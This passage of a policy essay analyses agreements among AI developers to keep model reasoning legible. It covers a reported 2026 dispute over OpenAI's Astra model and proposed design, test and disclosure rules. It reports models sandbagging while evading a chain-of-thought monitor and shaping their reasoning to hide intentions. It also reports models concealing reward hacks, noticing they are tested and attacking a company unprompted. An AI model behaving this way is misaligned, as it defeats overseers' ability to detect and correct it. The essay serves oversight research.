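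Making opaque AI safer can also destroy an agreement. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a safety breakthrough that every company adopts but that leaves AI as risky as before. The usual explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one is less dangerous.

This can happen in the two-developer example. Suppose *g* is 20, both developers comply and the risk of disaster is 5%. Researchers then invent a tool that halves the extra danger from opaque AI, so the risk is 12.5% if one developer is opaque and 15% if both are. A lone defector now gets 50 + 20 − 25 = 45, more than the 40 it gets when both comply. A developer that stays legible while its rival defects gets 5, against 20 if it defects too. Both therefore go opaque, and the tool has tripled the risk from 5% to 15%. If the tool instead removed nearly all of the extra danger, the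 risk would stay close to 5% even with both developers opaque, and there would be little reason to keep the restriction.

### Voluntary, domestic or international

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. Each has a counterpart in the example, which here uses *g* = 20.

| Condition | In the example |
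|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer must think the other at least 50% likely to comply |
| High shared gains from cooperation | Each gets 40 if both comply |
| Low exposure if the other defects | Complying alone brings −10, against 0 for defecting too |
| Low advantage from defecting | Defecting alone brings 30, against 40 for complying |
| High shared losses if both defect | Each gets 0 |

Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Joint research could lower *g* directly if it made legible AI cheaper to develop. They admit that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, which may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that makes up for the lost time, *g*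 is small and a developer loses little by waiting for a plan people can understand.

The example shows why, as IAPS argues, the kind of coordination needed depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefit to society. In the example, *g* is only money that moves from one developer to the other, but better plans can also create new value. If opaque AI added more than 40 to each developer's half of the prize, both developers would be better off without a rule, though the harm to other people could outweigh their gain.

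Voluntary agreements suit a small tax. Below *g* = 10, a developer would use legible AI anyway. When *g* is between 10 and 30, companies mainly need to convince each other that they will comply, and publishing test results may be enough. The industry norms in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) are of this kind. The brief asks developers, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice, but a company could say that all else is no longer equal once the tax is large.

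Competition law can also make it harder for companies to agree. Lawfare explains that US courts may treat a coordinated pause as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is the standard example of an illegal restraint of trade. A court might treat a legibility agreement differently, because it would limit which plans companies' AI may act on rather than how much they sell. But companies unsure how a court would rule may avoid making the explicit promises they need to trust each other.

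Above 30, they need a penalty as well as trust. A government can impose one through domestic law by fining defectors or refusing to buy from them. This works well if all the serious competitors are under its control.

If one developer is abroad, the law may protect very little. Suppose *g* is 40 and only the home developer has to comply. The home developer gets −30 while its foreign rival gets 50, and the risk of disaster is 20%, compared with 25% if both were opaque. The law has reduced the risk by 5 points and shifted 40 of the home developer's 50 to its foreign rival. The government would be under strong pressure to repeal it, so a large tax calls for an international agreement.

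States could reward compliance as well as penalize defection. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If complying at *g* = 40 brings 40 and defecting brings 50, shared discoveries worth more than 10 make complying the better choice, provided that a defector loses them. Gan gets a similar result when every lab publishes its findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is slower and less complete, and a state may refuse to share discoveries that have military uses.

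Since the size of the tax is unknown, IAPS recommends steps that make sense whether it is large or small. Governments should start building ways to verify compliance, and researchers outside the companies should look for ways to monitor and control new designs in case the current ones can't be preserved.

### If the agreement collapses

A temporary rule may be worse than none if developers keep to legible AI for several years while the advantage of opaque designs grows. When the agreement breaks, they would all rush to put large amounts of computing power into designs they have hardly used. Capabilities could then jump suddenly, leaving less time to find problems than if opaque AI had developed gradually.

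The example shows how quickly an agreement could break. As *g* rises from 20 to 28, both developers may go on complying, but each now needs to be 90% confident that the other will comply, up from 50%. A rumour that would have done no harm when *g* was 20 can then end the agreement. Once *g* passes 30, defecting is so profitable that both developers defect even with complete trust, unless there is a penalty.

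The jump could be large. In Gan's scenario, the computing power available to a lab doubles every six months. The median guess in the survey described earlier was that opaque designs would be ten times as efficient. If so, switching to them would be like getting about 20 months of that growth at once. Developers would probably need time to make the new designs work, which would spread out the jump.

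But the years before the collapse also count. Suppose the example's probabilities are the risk in each of two periods. Without a rule, both developers use opaque plans throughout, and the chance of a disaster at some point is 1 − 0.75<sup>2</sup>, or 44%. With a rule that holds for one period and then collapses, the chance is 29% if the second period is no more dangerous than it would have been without the rule. The temporary rule would do more harm than good only if the rush after the collapse raised the second period's risk from 25% to more than about 41%. If the rule held for two periods out of three, the last period's risk would have to exceed about 53%, though a longer wait could also make the rush worse.

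The time gained can also make the last period safer. Researchers could study models they understand relatively well, use them for safety research and test ways to control their successors. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Gan fitted that figure to a scenario in which safety rules reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, rather than measuring it. In the model, the danger of training stronger AI also depends on how much capability the AI gains, so a sudden jump does extra harm only by leaving less time to learn. Someone who thinks sudden change is dangerous in itself has reason to give the objection more weight.

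A temporary rule is probably worth having if developers use the time to make opaque AI safer and can lift the restriction gradually. They could agree beforehand on the evidence that would justify relaxing it, then allow less readable designs in stages. A developer would then gain less by defecting early than if the whole restriction were due to end at once, and there would be a smaller change to reverse if something went wrong.

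## Have developers kept reasoning readable without a binding rule?

AI companies have already tried something close to a voluntary agreement. In July 2025, researchers from rival developers jointly asked the industry to track how readable its models' reasoning was. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that its own tests had found harder to monitor than the previous one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that people on both sides of the resulting argument had co-written the 2025 request.

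### What developers asked of one another

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. The 41 authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but they wrote as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything.

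They also let a developer go ahead with a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor, as long as it had considered the matter and documented its decision. A developer could accept a small loss of monitorability if that dramatically improved alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what people want. The authors were wary of firmer promises because grading a model's reasoning directly, which can make the text less trustworthy, might still make models safer.

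In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended four norms in a brief that qualifies each of them.

| Norm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Develop standard tests and publish the results | Developers report "as appropriate", once standard tests exist |
| Don't train chains of thought to look nice | Applies "all else equal" |
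| Prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning | Applies "all else equal", and only until other ways of inspecting a model work as well |
| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature | Sets no minimum score |

The preference for designs that need written text is the closest thing here to a joint pledge on latent reasoning. It gives developers a reason to hesitate before using such reasoning, but a rival couldn't use the pledge to prove that anyone had cheated. The Forum illustrates the last norm with an easy case, in which a hypothetical developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much less legible. Competing developers are more likely to face a choice that offers a large gain in capability for a moderate loss of legibility, and the brief gives no guidance on that.

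Disclosure was still patchy when *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper recommends that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Roughly, naturalness is whether the text reads like ordinary language, faithfulness is whether it reflects what led to the answer, detection is how well a monitor catches misbehaviour, and uplift is how much reading the text helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covered all four. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the companies, so a company that leaves one out can't argue that reporting it is impossible. The gaps make it harder for each company to see whether its rivals are keeping their models monitorable.

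### The leak about Astra

*The Information* reported on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that if the news was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

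Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". In the two-developer example, a false rumour can start such a race if each developer complies only when it trusts the other to comply.

Pachocki confirmed a limit on depth but did not confirm that OpenAI had used recurrent depth. He didn't deny it either, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies some use. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests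 three or four loops, but this is a guess.

The essay adds that a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs them once. Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's depth figure but worried that OpenAI had set the number of loops low and could raise it under competitive pressure. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive, but a looped model might be trained cheaply with a few loops and then run with many.

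It's unclear whether many loops would be worth having. One small research model ran with up to 64 loops, but the largest published looped model the essay mentions uses only two.

A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. In experiments that the essay's author helped with, a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of maths problem it could solve without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would increase that length about sixfold. The author isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. But Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who had been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such limits, reported a similar view, that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

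Limiting the length of unreadable reasoning for each token also doesn't necessarily limit it across a whole answer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped designs in which the early passes over a new token can read records left by the late passes over previous tokens, so written text is no longer the only way for information to return to the lower layers. Such a model would still write tokens, but they could be filler. With four passes per token, an unreadable chain could run through thousands of passes over 1,000 tokens. It's unclear from Pachocki's statement whether Astra works this way.

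Outsiders had little way to check any of this. Pachocki's figure was a ratio relative to GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI had kept secret when it released the model. Redwood Research wants every company to report its models' opaque serial depth and have the figures externally verified.

Several critics worried less about Astra than about what rivals would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that the problem remained even if OpenAI went no further. Other experts told Kahn that OpenAI could normalize the technique and that competitors would then extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the industry would lose a way to investigate incidents. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions in July 2026, reading their chains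 of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The detailed results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
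| The same ability (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that reads only its reasoning | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought. OpenAI's figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In one test, Astra was told not to think about a trivia question while answering it. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it still got the answer right. A model that can do this on request might also be able to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought.

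The maths figures come from the UK AI Security Institute and give the length of problem each model solves half the time. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. For the last row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

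Other results were better. When OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems that were too hard to solve without writing, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. A similar monitor caught almost all sabotage in OpenAI's simulated codebase. When Astra wasn't told to hide anything, it was harder to monitor mostly because it wrote shorter chains of reasoning that left out evidence, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases.

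OpenAI released Astra anyway because it found in tests that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that some of that evidence came from reading the chain of thought. If Astra can control what it writes there, reassuring reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions. His objection doesn't apply to tests of behaviour alone, but those can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, and didn't regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

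### Did the new architecture cause the decline?

Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI by the time of the release. He called the drop in monitorability concerning, but attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to training directly on the reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

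Mowshowitz doubts that intelligence explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve five-to-nine-minute maths problems without writing, not 31-minute ones. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had also found that further training made reasoning models worse at controlling their chains of thought, the opposite of what happened with Astra. He suspects that recurrent depth contributed, and that Astra's training data may have included many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

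OpenAI knows far more about Astra's training than he does, but in its system card it expresses confidence about the architecture without describing a comparison that would let others check the claim. The most useful comparison would be between two models that differ only in looping. OpenAI's assurance is also about controllability, while recurrent depth would be expected to affect mainly what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The November study of how monitorability changes over a model's life did link some architectural changes to that ability.

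A developer can also lose readability by mistake. Before Astra, Anthropic's Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did. Mowshowitz suggests this may be because Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning text. The Forum's norm against making that text look nice is meant to prevent such training.

### Pachocki's call for mandatory limits

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI's main method of checking its models was weakening. The method depends on never grading a model's reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chains of thought from users largely to protect this method, since public complaints could have created pressure to clean up the reasoning.

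Pachocki thinks this separation is breaking down because models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. He also points to the two trends described earlier, models' growing control over their written reasoning and their shrinking need for it. All of this can happen without a developer deciding that readable reasoning is no longer worth keeping.

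He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The essay also shows why Pachocki might want someone else to enforce the bar. He doesn't think the field should collectively speed up AI research greatly, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI is steering its research towards AI that improves AI, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He says OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, but a company in that position has an obvious interest in a rule that also holds back its rivals.

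His safety bar would tie development to confidence in safety, and he hopes to get some of that confidence from tools that read a model's internal activity, so the bar would not necessarily be a legibility restriction. OpenAI likewise promises to maintain monitorability but says this need not depend on the chain of thought. It also pledges not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit.

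### Did OpenAI break the norms?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the leak was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That line is hard to find in the Forum's brief. A developer that loops its layers a few times can still prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It considered monitorability before release and judged that better alignment outweighed the loss of monitorability, a kind of trade that the 2025 paper had allowed for.

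OpenAI did best on publishing results. It reported figures that made its new flagship model look worse than the old one, and it must have begun that testing well before the leak. It was less open about the architecture, and even the limit on depth became public only after a journalist had found a source. Outsiders also had limited access. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two days and had never had access to Sol's, and the UK institute ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability on longer agentic tasks.

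Voluntary norms led OpenAI to publish bad news about its own product, but they gave no one grounds to stop the release. They may still have restrained OpenAI, which might otherwise have used many more loops, though there is no way to know. The public reaction was a mild penalty, since OpenAI had to defend itself within hours, and other developers will have noticed.

Developers may also have had little to gain from abandoning readable reasoning. The essay on Astra's architecture quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it were about 1.38 times as large. That is far below the tenfold efficiency advantage that safety researchers guessed latent reasoning might bring, although size and efficiency are different measures. Norms that have held so far could still fail if the gain were larger.

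If OpenAI is right about the cause, Astra became harder to monitor mostly through ordinary improvements that every developer is pursuing, so even a binding ban on latent reasoning wouldn't have prevented most of the decline. Mowshowitz writes that he would much rather the drop were OpenAI's fault, because OpenAI could then fix it.

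## Should a rule cover a model's design, its test results or disclosure?

A ban on latent reasoning is a rule about how developers build a model. Rivals could instead agree on what a model must be unable to do, what its developer must publish, or which of its plans a person must understand and approve. These rules differ in how precise, easy to evade and burdensome they are. They also apply at different times, as in these examples for an AI that controls a power grid.

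| Wording | Example | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Design limit | The model may do only so much calculation between readable steps | Before training |
| Required test result | The model must be unable to sabotage a simulated grid without its monitor noticing | After training, before anyone uses the model |
| Duty to disclose | The developer must publish facts about the design and test results every six months | At each report, but it never stops a model |
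| Human approval | An engineer must understand and approve any plan that could cut power to 10,000 homes | Before the AI carries out each such plan |

### Putting a number on the design

A design rule could set a numerical limit on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations a model can run without passing through anything readable. But someone has to decide what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the user and concede that it will often take judgement. Sheffield and colleagues are more specific, counting text as readable if the model learned to produce it from material people can understand, still uses the same vocabulary, and still treats the words as words. The last condition stops a developer from translating a model's internal numbers into text and back and calling the result readable reasoning.

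One estimate puts a standard model's depth at roughly *L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *D* + log<sub>2</sub> *T* + 17) steps, where *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of the internal state and *T* the number of tokens. For example, if a model has 60 layers and a width of 8,192 and processes a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer then adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total depth of 5,160.

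If the developer runs all 60 layers four times before each token, the depth rises to 20,640, the same as an ordinary model with 240 layers. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. A limit of 17,000 would let this model loop three times but not four. It would also rule out the looped designs described earlier, in which an unreadable chain continues from token to token.

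With 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the same model would have a depth of 5.16 million. Almost any depth limit would rule out long latent reasoning, so rivals don't need to agree on an exact figure to do that. They are more likely to argue about looped models, which can be only slightly deeper than ordinary ones. Some looped models can loop more often on harder problems, so the limit would have to cover how developers run a model as well as how they build it.

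A model's reported depth also depends on how it is calculated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that estimates depth in seconds, whereas a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The program gives 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B, and the hand calculation gives 11,662. If the limit for this model were 13,000, its developer could comply by using the hand calculation, without changing the model. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method and effort for both.

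The definition of readable can make a much bigger difference. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many words at once and then revises the draft over several passes, carrying forward some internal numbers along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read what the model carries between passes, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues treat it as a deep model. They accept that researchers can often work out what the internal numbers represent, but expect this to get harder as models grow. Two honest developers could therefore agree to the same depth limit and still disagree about whether this model exceeds it.

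Even so, a design limit has the big practical advantage that a developer can calculate a model's depth before paying for training, when the design is still easy to change. The limit would also barely restrict ordinary models, because even a huge increase in their size adds little depth. The main drawback is that developers would have to give up latent reasoning, and nobody knows how much they would lose by doing so.

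### What a design limit misses

Depth measures how much a model could work out without writing anything readable, but not whether the text it does write makes sense. A model's depth stays the same if its reasoning becomes garbled during training, or if a developer trains it to combine several written steps into one. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can settle before training. They also suspect that garbled text will be easier to fix if models stay shallow.

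The measure can also flag the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers only because it runs a long series of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition.

A model's behaviour can change substantially during training while its design stays the same. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The model did not disclose about 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and about 36.4% by the end.

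Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the silence. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, had already reported a similar effect. The researchers rewarded agents for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. Light pressure of this kind made the agents more capable and better behaved, but under heavy pressure they hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant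 rate.

A depth limit would apply to Google's model in the same way at the end of the training run as at the start. Rivals who want to keep reasoning informative would also need a rule about training, or a test that detects when reasoning has become less informative.

### Requiring a model to fail at sabotage

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a test in 2026. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it can't carry out serious sabotage without its monitor catching it. The model would have to meet this condition before the developer's own staff used it, no matter how long the company waited to release it.

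In the test, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must do secretly. The grid AI, for example, might have to relieve congestion while leaving one substation open to attack. A second AI of about the same ability monitors it, using the developer's usual tools for inspecting a model's internal activity. The testers first help the model do as well as it can at the secret task, because they want to know whether it could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to.

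Hubinger designed the rule for people who disagree about readable reasoning. Those who think latent reasoning makes a model impossible to monitor will expect models that use it to fail the test, while those who think researchers will learn to read internal activity will expect them to pass. Both can sign because the rule doesn't require either side to give up its view before the test. People who disagree about training on written reasoning can also sign. Some think this training would make models spell out more of what they are doing, and if they are right, the monitor should catch more sabotage.

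The rule also lets a developer whose model fails choose between improving the monitor and undoing whatever made the model harder to watch. Unlike a depth limit, the test also accounts for ordinary progress. As models get better at working without writing out their reasoning, developers have to improve their monitors or stop using the new models. Hubinger expected that monitors would still catch current models, so the rule probably wouldn't block any developers at first.

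A rule on test results is less precise than it looks, however, because the results depend heavily on the choice of task. OpenAI's monitors caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage of code, but when they read only its reasoning, they caught few of its deliberate wrong answers. Hubinger thinks preparing the model is the trickiest part. If testers give it too little help, a dangerous model may pass, but if they train it heavily against the monitor, the test may become too strict to be useful. He suggests matching the pressure to avoid detection that the model would realistically meet in its normal training. Two companies could estimate that pressure very differently, and each would have a reason to choose the lower estimate.

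### Would the evidence come in time?

Hubinger's critics object that a test result arrives when a fair decision is least likely, because people have already spent months on the model and want to use it. The critics expect these people to argue about whether the testers gave the model too much help, or whether an improved monitor is now good enough, and to have the same argument about every new model. If the architecture caused the failure, fixing it means training the model again from the beginning. The critics expect a company to do some light retraining instead and then repeat the test. OpenAI released Astra after finding it harder to monitor, which gives the critics' view some support, although OpenAI had not promised to meet any pass mark.

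The critics also point out that a sabotage test covers only behaviour that someone has thought to test for. People who read a model's reasoning sometimes notice things they weren't looking for. Cheng gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had more control over its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

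A new design may also do its damage too slowly for a test to catch it early. Suppose today's models can solve problems of up to four minutes without writing, and ordinary designs double that with each generation. A new design starts at the same four minutes but triples it each time:

| Generation | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
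| 3 | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 4 | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

A test of the first generation would show no difference, and the gap in the second could easily be noise. By the fourth, the difference would be obvious, but the company may have already built its software, chips and research around the new design. The critics therefore want to decide on architecture now, while companies have little invested in the new design.

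Others reply that clear evidence makes a design easier to stop. A safety team that can show a failed test is more likely to keep the design out of the next model than a team that can only predict trouble. Without evidence, the team is asking its company to give up a possible advantage because of a harm nobody has seen. The critics agree that evidence would help, but doubt that anyone can produce it before the company has trained the model.

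Which side is right may depend on how far a design departs from familiar ones. Waiting for test results risks little if a model only loops twice, since that is a small change. But developers have no experience of monitoring anything close to a model that takes a thousand latent steps, and if such a model proved both profitable and impossible to monitor, its developer would find it very hard to give up. That is a good reason to set a generous depth limit before the evidence comes in and to use tests for designs below it. One critic of Hubinger's proposal also favours combining design limits with tests, partly because a limit on architecture would leave less to dispute once a model is finished.

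### Making developers publish what they know

Redwood Research published a proposal for disclosure on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. The proposal would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never intends to sell. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can drop a bad design more cheaply at the prototype stage.

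The proposal starts with architecture. Companies would regularly report the range of opaque serial depth across these models and whether their AI agents communicate or store memories in a form people can't read. Outsiders would verify the reports but might not need to see the designs. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements.

Next, companies would publish their evidence on how well the models can be monitored and how this varies with design and training. Ideally this would include stress tests like the ones in Hubinger's proposal. Independent experts would see the full results and check that each company had described them accurately. They would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. They might do this every six months, and again whenever a new method produced a much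 deeper model.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning. It would explain how the company identifies such designs, what evidence would convince it that one is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into them.

A company could do all of this and still build a model that reasons entirely in its internal numbers. In the earlier example with two developers, disclosure can build trust but can't stop a developer that gains by defecting anyway. Rivals could also learn from reports on unreleased prototypes that they are falling behind, whereas they can learn little about a model's capabilities from a depth figure.

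Disclosure itself takes staff time and gives up some secrecy, which is a small burden compared with retraining a model. But a company can game disclosure by choosing easy tests or blacking out the awkward parts, so Redwood wants outsiders to see the unredacted results.

Publishing results without a pass mark also gives developers less reason to manipulate them, as one of Hubinger's critics argued, because the results can't block a model. Developers can therefore include tests that are too new or unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. In one such test, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden fault and see whether investigators can find it. Regular testing by outsiders can also reveal a trend across companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and reports that several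 of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Requiring a person to approve the plan

None of these rules would necessarily stop plan B, the grid plan that nobody can explain. A shallow model could propose it in plain English, even if the model had failed to carry out sabotage in every test and its developer had published everything about it. Only a requirement that a person understand and approve the plan addresses the problem directly, and it comes closest to a full legibility restriction.

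It is also the hardest to word. A regulator could define a consequential plan by its possible effects, such as the number of homes that might lose power. But an operator could divide plan B into nineteen small plans, each easy to read and below the threshold. The rule would have to treat steps that depend on one another as a single plan.

The rule would also need to define "understand". An engineer's signature is weak evidence that they understood a plan, so the rule could require them to predict the plan's effects correctly before signing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such tests should ideally use people, but that researchers usually use AI judges because they are much faster. If the rule copied those tests, passing would show only that another AI could follow the plan.

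The more plans an AI proposes, the more time people need to understand them. Suppose the grid AI proposes 1,000 plans a day, 20 of them are consequential, and an engineer needs half an hour to understand each of those 20. That is ten hours of work a day. If the AI's use grows tenfold, the work grows to 100 hours a day, enough for about 13 engineers on eight-hour shifts. An operator that doesn't want to hire them will be tempted to let its existing staff approve plans they haven't understood.

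Most of this burden falls on the grid operator rather than the company that built the AI, so an agreement among developers can't easily impose the requirement. Regulators of power grids, hospitals or banks are better placed to impose it because they already oversee the people who would have to approve the plans. Developers could meanwhile agree on a generous depth limit and publish their sabotage tests. They could add a pass mark once they have settled how much help the model should get in the test.

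## Can a developer promise to comply only if its rivals do?

A developer that would accept a limit on opaque designs may still refuse to adopt one first. It can instead make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only once all the rivals it names, or enough of them, have made the same promise. The promise usually names *n* parties and takes effect when *k* of them have signed.

### Why signing early costs little

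Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are considering a limit. With numbers like those in the two-developer example, each gets 40 if all three comply and 0 if none does. A developer gets −10 if it complies while a rival doesn't, and 30 if it doesn't comply while the other two do.

Alder thinks each rival is 40% likely to follow its lead, so the chance that both will is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If Alder promises unconditionally, it expects 0.16 × 40 − 0.84 × 10 = −2, so it would do better to promise nothing. If its promise takes effect only when all three have signed, Alder has a 16% chance of getting 40 and otherwise stays at 0, so it expects 6.4. If Alder signs in January and Cedar holds out until June, Alder can keep using opaque AI until then, having revealed only that it is willing to stop.

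The trigger doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat afterwards. If opaque AI is profitable enough that a cheat gets 50 instead of 30, each developer gains by breaking the rule as soon as it takes effect. A developer that plans to cheat will even be keen to sign, because its signature is needed to bind the other two. Alder then has to worry that its rivals will sign and cheat, and it may refuse to sign for that reason.

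A promise can also stay conditional after it takes effect, so that it lapses if the others catch someone cheating. Suppose the payoffs are per quarter and the developers look ten quarters ahead. Keeping the rule brings 40 a quarter, or 400 in total. A cheat gets 50 a quarter until the others find out and 0 after that, so a developer gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight quarters. The threat of ending the agreement is much weaker if two quarters of opaque AI would be enough to win the whole market. In either case, the threat depends on inspection to detect cheating.

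### How many signatures?

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its target. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the target is missed. The bonus gives even people who expect the project to fail a reason to sign.

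If *k* were two, Alder and Birch would be bound once they both signed, and Cedar could stay out and collect 30 while they got −10 each. Each developer would rather be the one left out, so probably none would sign. If *k* is three, a developer that stays out gets 0, so it has no reason to stay out. But any one of the three can then block the agreement.

The organiser doesn't have to pick *k*. In the binary conditional contribution mechanism, described by Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler in 2018, each participant states the smallest total number of contributors at which it would join. The mechanism then finds the largest group in which every member's condition is met. Suppose five developers answer 2, 3, 3, 5 and "never". The first three are bound because each accepts a group of three. The fourth would join only if all five did, and the fifth never would, so both stay free. Reischmann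 and Oechssler showed that participants who keep revising their answers, without taking risks that others could exploit, end up at an efficient outcome.

These schemes assume that someone can collect what people pledged, as a crowdfunding site does by charging its backers' cards. Nobody can hold a developer's future model designs in escrow, so a developer that signs a promise to keep them understandable still has to keep that promise month after month.

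### Montreal and Kyoto

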